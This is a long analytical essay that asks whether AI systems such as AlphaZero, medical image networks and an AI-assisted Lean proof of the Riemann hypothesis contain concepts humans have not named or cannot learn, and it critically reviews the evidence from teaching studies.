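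*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports a sharper divergence from human concepts in a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six human concepts were up to about 85% accurate in the early layers. By the 15th of the 18 layers, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%. The paper describes the later layers as increasingly "alien".

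Human concepts may be harder to detect in the later layers because the network has to output a move and doesn't need to keep a fact about the centre of the board in a readable form once it has used it. The probes were also trained on far less data, since the labelled positions came from a collection of only 1,500. Even if human concepts do fade in the later layers, separate evidence is needed to show that other useful concepts replace them.

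The same network played much worse in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, and the accuracy of the best probe for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) fell from 84% to 72%. A concept that depends on familiar arrangements of the pieces is narrower than the human version, so people may have nothing to learn from the difference.

### Finding concepts without naming them

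Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Schut and colleagues developed a method that needed no labels, based on AlphaZero's choices between plans. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these positions were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because some concept was more strongly present in it. (They also allowed for the reverse, where the chosen line avoids something.) The concept is a list of weights, v, one for each activation in a layer. The method looks for

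the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen line and a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping this sum small sets most of the weights to zero, which makes the vector "sparse" and removes irrelevant information. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would also satisfy these conditions, so the calculation must exclude it somehow. Using several worse lines for each position makes it less likely that v is a mixture of unrelated ideas.

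Schut and colleagues first tested the approach on familiar strategic themes, for which they had known answers. The inequalities held in 92% of cases not used to calculate the vectors. Unknown concepts had no answers to check against, so they searched for other positions where the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. They called these positions prototypes and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

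### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

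This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the rule for choosing a student, so the filter may have discarded candidates that no student tried to learn.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from an equal number of directions from each set:

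novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better, regardless of the number of directions used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

The novelty score measures whether an idea is typical of AlphaZero's games, not whether people know it. Grandmasters may fully understand a plan but rarely use it because it is risky or slow.

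Schut and colleagues also compared the human games as a group with AlphaZero's. They took 17,184 positions from each group and calculated the rank of the network's activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them all. At layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and judging positions, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The ranks of the raw inputs were almost equal (730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's), so the difference was not due to AlphaZero's positions being more varied to begin with.

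The researchers treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. By that measure, the activations from AlphaZero's games contain about 5% more concepts than those from human games. But the extra directions could also come from unusual arrangements of pieces that nobody would find useful to learn about, so the difference suggests where to look for new concepts without showing what the extra directions represent.

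### Four grandmasters take the test

The surviving concepts were then shown to four elite players. The 2023 preprint lists Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave as participants in its acknowledgements, but does not link names to results. Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' study, so at least one player knew AlphaZero's style.

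Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles unaided. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, including some of the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts.

The preprint gives the scores as percentages. Three players saw 36 puzzles and one saw 48 over the three phases, or 12 and 16 per phase, so readers can work out the counts behind the percentages.

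| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the same counts except for the fourth player's final score, which it lists as 7 of 15. That makes the total 24 of 51, or 47%.

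All four players improved, but they solved only 11 more puzzles in total. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. With eight gains, two losses and a net total of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3, however the changes were spread across the concepts. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. It is probably not pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

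The puzzles used before and after teaching were also different. The researchers divided them at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles in each set, an easier set after teaching can look like learning. The player with the lowest starting score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, which luck in the first phase could partly explain.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players search for non-obvious moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, and found that training on one concept's puzzles also improved play in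 random positions. The grandmasters may also have learned something about AlphaZero's general style as well as the particular concepts.

The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have trusted familiar strategies more. The researchers call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right.

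### One success and one failure

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for a concept, then two of the four new ones. The concept combines improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

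The detour is useful, though it looks pointless, because the pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players have long used bishop moves to provoke weaknesses. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's way of combining this technique with a long-term queen sacrifice may be new.

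In the final phase, the same player found a bishop move that would force a black rook into a passive position before White played on the other side of the board. The player also found a quiet move that stopped a pawn advance while bringing two pieces into play. Neither move looks much like the bishop's detour, so the player had not just memorised a pattern.

The other concept involves gaining space, meaning control of more of the board, even if it means giving up a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but missed some of the plan behind it. In the final phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn at the edge of the board to damage Black's pawn structure. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left the rook badly placed, and White could keep advancing.

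Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably did not learn this concept and may have needed more examples. But the player already knew the idea of giving up material for space, which is common in chess, and disagreed about whether it was worth doing in this position. A few examples may not be enough to change a judgement built up over thousands of games.

### Which kind of gap did AlphaZero reveal?

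The grandmaster study included only part of the test for distinguishing the kinds of gap. It measured how well players did before and after studying examples, but not whether they could learn a concept from a description or explain one to another player. The results are therefore compatible with both unnamed and tacit concepts.

Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words. Their best summary of one is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. They argue that any description would resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept might need a new term. But people often define new things in old words, as the mathematicians did with the natural slope of a knot. A more informative test would be to have strong players spend a few weeks on many puzzles for a single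 concept and then try to write a rule for it.

The individual moves were much easier to explain. The grandmasters could say in ordinary chess language why the provoked pawn mattered, or what a queen move prevented. This fits an argument in *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) that existing chess vocabulary, together with calculation, is roughly sufficient for any single position. But nobody could state clearly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They may share an idea that players can learn to recognise, or the vector may combine several ideas that happen to be useful in similar positions.

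Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero weights familiar concepts differently from human players partly because people learn and play under different conditions. People learn principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which moves they consider. They also play against the clock and against opponents who get tired and make mistakes. A player with a winning position will often simplify it to reduce the risk of a mistake, while AlphaZero has no such reason to avoid long, complicated plans. If this is right, some of the M − H the study found consists of new combinations of human concepts.

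The study could not have shown that AlphaZero contains structure inaccessible to humans. Its first filter was designed to keep only what another network could learn from examples. A person might still fail to learn something a network can, but the five concepts on which players did not improve had only four examples each, so they are weak evidence that the concepts are even difficult, let alone inaccessible. The discarded candidates are no better as evidence, because no one tried to learn them. Some were already familiar to people, and others applied to a single position.

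### Can language models put chess ideas into words?

No replication of the grandmaster experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) is the nearest follow-up, but it tests descriptions instead of examples. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why a chess engine rates one move above another. Each explanation had to include a motif, a feature of the position that the model defined both in words and as a short program that returns yes or no.

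For each of 100 test positions, a good motif should be present in later positions where the player has kept an advantage. It should be absent from positions that follow a weaker first move and from near misses, where the player starts well and then goes wrong. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups. When the researchers simply asked for motifs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. Many of the models' answers relied on superficial details, such as which squares the two queens stood on.

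Press and Golubev then had each model propose motifs one at a time and tested every proposal on 200,000 positions. They kept those that appeared more often in winning positions than in losing ones and did not overlap too much with existing motifs. With motifs from this process, Fable 5 averaged 29.6%, the highest of the eight models.

That is still low, but the rest may also be possible to describe. Choosing the best motif from all eight models with hindsight would have raised the average to 66%, so better descriptions often existed and the method failed to select them. The study did not look inside the chess engine, so its motifs might be unrelated to how the engine chooses moves.

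Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred the one based on tested motifs 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 71%), so the preference could be due to chance. The study did not test whether the explanations improved their play.

Most of the motifs were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. One of the unusual motifs is present when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. It has no established name, but a chess player can understand it from a sentence or two. If learning it helped people play, it would be a clear example of an unnamed concept.

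### What move 37 added to human Go

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the most famous candidate for a machine-only concept. The move was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it from above. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, explains in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Press and Golubev note that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000.

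Go players before 2016 already had the vocabulary to describe what was unusual about AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line. They had the concept of a shoulder hit and a rule about where to use it, which AlphaGo broke successfully, but they lacked a way of telling when breaking the rule is a good idea. Kim doubts that people have learned to generalise from the move, whereas Silver says that players now consider it reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Neither cites a test. Someone could settle the question by showing professionals new positions, only some of which call for a shoulder hit on the fifth line. AlphaGo's search may also have contributed to the move.

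The evidence about human Go as a whole is better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and others used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier new moves. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

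Players could have improved without learning a new concept. Silver recounts that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human sequences for playing in the corners of the board, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study the program's sequences, which players can memorise without understanding why they work. Others may have become more willing to try moves their teachers had told them to avoid.

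The timing suggests that Go players needed to do more than watch AlphaGo to improve. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, citing a related paper by Shin, Kim and Kim, points out that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's success, when Leela Zero, a strong Go program that anyone could download, became available. Players could then try their own moves against a superhuman opponent and see how it would reply. The timing alone doesn't show that this caused the improvement, but Schut and colleagues propose something similar for future experiments. The grandmasters in their study saw a few fixed lines of AlphaZero's analysis and could not ask what was wrong with the moves they had preferred.

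## What do image and medical models detect that people had missed?

People had played chess and Go for centuries before machines overtook them, but some image models succeed at tasks that no expert had tried to learn, such as telling a person's sex from a photograph of the inside of their eye. Eye doctors already know their patients' sex and have no reason to look for it there, so their inability to see it is weak evidence about what people could see. Stronger evidence comes from finding a cue and trying to teach it to people.

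### Telling a man's retina from a woman's

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors for heart disease. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both test groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. This means that the network would score a random man's photograph as more male than a random woman's about 97% of the time.

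To find out what the network was using, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. Eye doctors described the maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map was for. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A heat map shows where the useful information is but not what it consists of. These maps may also be incomplete, because they came from smaller, less accurate networks than those that produced the main results.

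Eye doctors' guesses about what reveals a person's sex in a retinal photograph ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs, and used it to test some of these ideas. One idea was that women's retinas have a patchwork pattern because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they would lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so it was probably not relying on the patchwork.

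Dieck and colleagues then slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed it most. After looking through hundreds of correctly classified photographs, they noticed that the angle between two veins near the disc tended to differ by sex. Yamashita and colleagues had already reached a similar result from anatomy. Women's eyeballs are slightly more rugby-ball-shaped, which brings the vessels closer together.

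People did little better than chance with these vessel angles. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a short tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%. The top scorers got about 70%, roughly what the luckiest of 210 people would get by guessing. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network used further features that were "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

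### Fifteen minutes of training

Three years later, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) taught people to do considerably better. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, they trained a network to recognise sex and used it to alter photographs until it rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures and heat maps, the researchers listed 14 differences, which they treated only as guesses and tested on new photographs.

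Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a set of 100 new photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in a further 400. Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. The second check was useful because it found a smaller gap in the number of branches, with men averaging 16 more than women, compared with 50 more in the first set.

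Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 eye doctors and 31 people who had never worked with such photographs. Everyone saw 100 pairs and picked the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short illustrated description of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards they judged another 100 pairs without feedback. AUC measures performance on this same task, so their scores can be compared with those of the networks, although the photographs differed. The table includes the network that Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained for *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*.

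| Who or what judged | Training | Correct choices from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | None for this task | 52% |
| Eye doctors | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Non-experts | None | 52% |
| Non-experts | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 photographs | 66% and 73% on two test sets |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 photographs | 93% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1,779,020 photographs | 97% |

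The eye doctors' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the chick-sexing study, in which novices improved greatly after reading a single sheet.

At least part of what the networks detected was therefore one or more concepts that people had not named. Every eye doctor knows the words in "a darker area around the optic disc", and people without medical training could apply that description within minutes.

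The description may not account for everything people learned. Judging from the published effect sizes, the number of branching points, the strongest of the five differences, would identify the man's eye in a pair about 58% of the time. Combining all five would reach about 65% if they were independent, but they aren't, because vessels with more branching points also have more branches. Yet people scored 66%. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that the description left out, or the test pairs may have been unusually clear. Testing one group with only the description and another with only the examples, as in the four-part test, could have settled this.

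Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as the researchers' network, and suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from it. But people and a network can score equally well using different cues, and networks trained on far more data do much better than both the people and that network.

Nobody has explained the remaining 31-point gap between trained people and the best network. Fifteen minutes is very little training for a visual skill, and chick sexers keep improving for years. The gap could come from a tacit concept that people would learn from thousands of examples, or from a large number of slight differences that add up, which would make it a size barrier. Dieck and colleagues' word "unconceivable" overstates the evidence, especially since people given better instructions three years later did much better than their quiz participants.

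### An Alzheimer's marker from inside a model

Delavari and colleagues inferred what to look for from pictures that a network produced. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, took a more direct route with Pleiades, a model of human DNA with 7 billion adjustable numbers. Pleiades processes fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using a blood sample.

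Researchers had already linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read each fragment's methylation and length from the last layer of Pleiades. But a probe shows only that information is present, so Goodfire applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer and estimated how much each resulting signal contributed to the diagnosis. Nine signals accounted for most of it, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

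If fragment length mattered that much, a simple formula based on it should work without Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. The researchers kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of their data from 81 people, and fitted a standard statistical model to them.

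When tested on 25 people from a separate study, this model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on methylation and 0.54 for one based on which types of cell the DNA came from. Combining all three kinds of information raised the AUC to 0.84.

These figures come from only 25 people, so they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the test cannot establish that length is the better marker. The full model was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which may mean that the marker is specific to Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and says that validation in larger groups is under way.

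If the result holds up, it will be a real discovery about an existing concept. Fragment length has a name and a unit, and cancer researchers already study it as an early sign of disease, but people had lacked a reason to measure it in Alzheimer's. A concept layer for diagnosing Alzheimer's might well have omitted fragment length, though its designers could have added it, since any laboratory in the field can calculate it. As with the knots, the network narrowed down where to look and people stated the relationship.

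### Race in X-rays

Researchers have had less success explaining how networks recognise race in medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social and legal category rather than a biological one (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. In the preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays had an AUC of at least 0.96 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

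The networks' recognition held up when the images were severely degraded. Performance stayed high after a filter removed everything but fine detail, leaving no anatomy that a person could make out. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. When Gichoya and colleagues shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels, the networks still did better than chance.

The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and lists of the patients' diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from chest X-rays hardly affected the networks, which still scored about 0.95.

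Gichoya and colleagues support the claim that radiologists cannot do this by citing a widespread belief in the profession that it is almost impossible. The belief is plausible, but radiologists have never had reason to practise. A fairer comparison would train them on several hundred labelled X-rays with feedback, then test them on new ones.

Later work has pointed to the way hospitals take and process images. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical factors, such as the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine, affect how well networks recognise race, and that correcting for them made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in some groups. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), race can be predicted from a count of how many pixels have each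 level of brightness, which holds no information about shape.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks identified race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart, mostly using information from outside the heart. Fat under the skin and image artefacts influenced the networks most. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it.

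Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to put the cues into words. Their system compares two sets of X-rays, proposes differences in plain language and checks each proposal against the full sets. They applied it to chest X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients. The differences included the positions of the tips of tubes and implanted ports, which may reflect hospital routine. Seven of the ten leading differences for Asian patients described the X-rays as normal in some way, while none of those for White patients did. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks rely largely on such non-biological cues.

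That conclusion is too strong. The system found differences between the two sets of images but did not test whether the network used them, for example by editing out the tubes. The network was only about 75% accurate. More importantly, Gichoya and colleagues' networks recognised race just as well in X-rays with no abnormal findings, so differences in how ill the patients looked cannot explain most of the networks' success.

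*RadDiff* relies on models trained on radiology reports, so it will tend to propose differences that radiologists already write about and could easily miss a subtle texture that has no name. On 57 known differences, its first answer was right 47% of the time, and on the hardest 13 it was right only 23% of the time.

The signal carries over to new patients and new hospitals, as a concept should, but it may not reflect a single distinction. Networks can find it in fine detail and in coarse brightness, and in fat as well as in most parts of a chest X-ray. This fits a mixture of many cues better than one property of the body, and a mixture would be unsurprising for a social category. Some of the cues, such as the patient's position, are familiar once someone identifies them. Nobody has yet shown that the known cues fully account for the best networks' accuracy, so the remaining cues could still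 include an unnamed concept.

Networks can also encode a patient's race without having been trained to predict it. *Reading Race* froze a network trained to detect disease and added a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* found that networks trained to diagnose one disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Any detailed enough summary of an X-ray may contain information about race, whether or not a diagnosis depends on it.

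### Patterns too faint to see

Adversarial examples provide the strongest candidates for inaccessible structure. In one such example, a photograph of a dog is altered so that a network classifies it as a cat, though it looks unchanged to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these examples exploit real patterns that people do not perceive, whereas many researchers had assumed that they exploit errors in the network.

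Their definition compares how well a feature predicts the answer before and after tampering. Suppose y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f(x) is the value of some feature in image x. The feature is useful if, averaged over many images,

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

meaning that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging change δ that is too small for people to notice:

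E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps with normal photographs, but an invisible change can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from such features alone. They altered photographs slightly until a network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the result is full of errors, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as birds. They trained a new network on these photographs, and it did well on normal photographs with correct labels. The faint changes that made the first network classify a dog as a cat must therefore have included something also present in real photographs of cats.

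One version of the experiment assigned the wrong labels at random, so the visible content of a photograph didn't help predict its label. Another gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label, for example labeling every dog a cat. A network could then have learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat and failed on real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the networks learned the faint features even in this version.

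In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training photographs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that networks trained on the altered photographs were harder to fool but less accurate on normal ones. Ordinary networks therefore seem to get some of their accuracy from patterns people cannot see.

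Buckner also discusses a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone that seems to point the other way. They showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose. People guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. But many of the images were artificial patterns that visibly resembled the label, such as yellow and black stripes that a network took for a school bus. Seeing that resemblance does not mean people could detect a change designed to be invisible. They also chose from a short list of labels, which is easier than naming the image unaided.

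It is unclear what non-robust features are, even if they predict well. Buckner argues that some may be artefacts, which arise from the way a system processes its input rather than from the objects themselves. Artefacts can still be useful. A photographer who understands lens flare, for example, can use it to work out where the sun was, even though the flare is not part of the scene. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of which artefacts to trust and which to discard.

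Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is still in use. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on making networks harder to fool, attributes their vulnerability mainly to non-robust features. But the explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates adversarial examples that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network. Only the first kind could involve structure that is inaccessible to people, because a blind spot isn't a useful regularity.

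Ilyas and colleagues describe the patterns that are real as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" is doubtful, because people might still understand a pattern too faint to see with the naked eye if they had help, just as they understand ultraviolet light. Software can subtract the original photograph from the altered one and amplify the difference a hundredfold. The result usually looks like noise, but many medical scans also look like noise to people who have not learned to read them.

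None of these studies gave people amplified images, labelled examples and weeks of practice, so none tested whether the patterns are inaccessible in the sense used here. The patterns might be familiar facts about photography, such as differences in how cameras or image compression treat fur and feathers. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a quirk of how people assembled a collection would also look like a real pattern. A useful next step would be to see which faint features still predict the right answer in photographs from an unrelated source, and then try to teach people to recognise those features.

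## Do the AI proofs of 2026 contain ideas people cannot understand?

A formal mathematical proof defines every term it uses, whereas nobody can yet say what the faint patterns in photographs consist of. People may still fail to understand such a proof. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026.

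The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

When extended to complex numbers, this function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Alpöge also proved a generalised version for a family of related functions.

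The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files. Alpöge released it with a four-page note and no readable paper. The explanation in the note was that Claude's attempts at readable text came to more than 250,000 pages, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the text is about 60,000 pages long.

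### What the checks established

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A successful check shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it does not explain why the theorem is true or identify which steps contain the important ideas.

A Lean certificate also does not guarantee that a formal statement means what readers think it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. For the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had already written a formal statement, which experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the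 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release.

Several independently written programs checked the proof, in case Lean itself had a bug, and accepted it. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of them took less than 28 minutes. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the original code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human had done so at the end of November, and quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

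### An outline with a gap in the middle

People did work out the overall shape of the argument within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains it using a weighted count of the primes. Let Λ(n) be the logarithm of p when n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over all n up to y, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The sum is the weighted count, and the remaining terms subtract its expected value, so G measures how far the primes stray from expectation. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G stays within about 0.05√y of a constant. If a zero had a real part β greater than ½, G would keep swinging by roughly y^β, which is much larger.

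The proof sets a ceiling on combinations of sums like G. For any small ε, it constructs a combination G_P for which

G_P(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout a stretch of numbers from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. A zero to the right of ½ would eventually push the combination through this ceiling, so there can't be one. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, which rules out zeros on the left too.

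The difficult part is proving that the ceiling holds. The argument for this uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and other advanced tools from number theory. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has written a working guide to this part with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the 265-page guide reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves.

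No complete account for human readers seems to have appeared by early December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Familiar theories in an unfamiliar combination

Much of the code is textbook material. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

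The proof uses tools from many parts of mathematics. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appeared to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

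Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* tried to measure this breadth by dividing mathematics into 35 fields and using software to assign the steps of five Lean proofs to them. Two of the proofs came from work with AI and three from people. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five. In 29% of the cases where one of its steps used another, the two steps were in different fields, which was also the highest share of the five.

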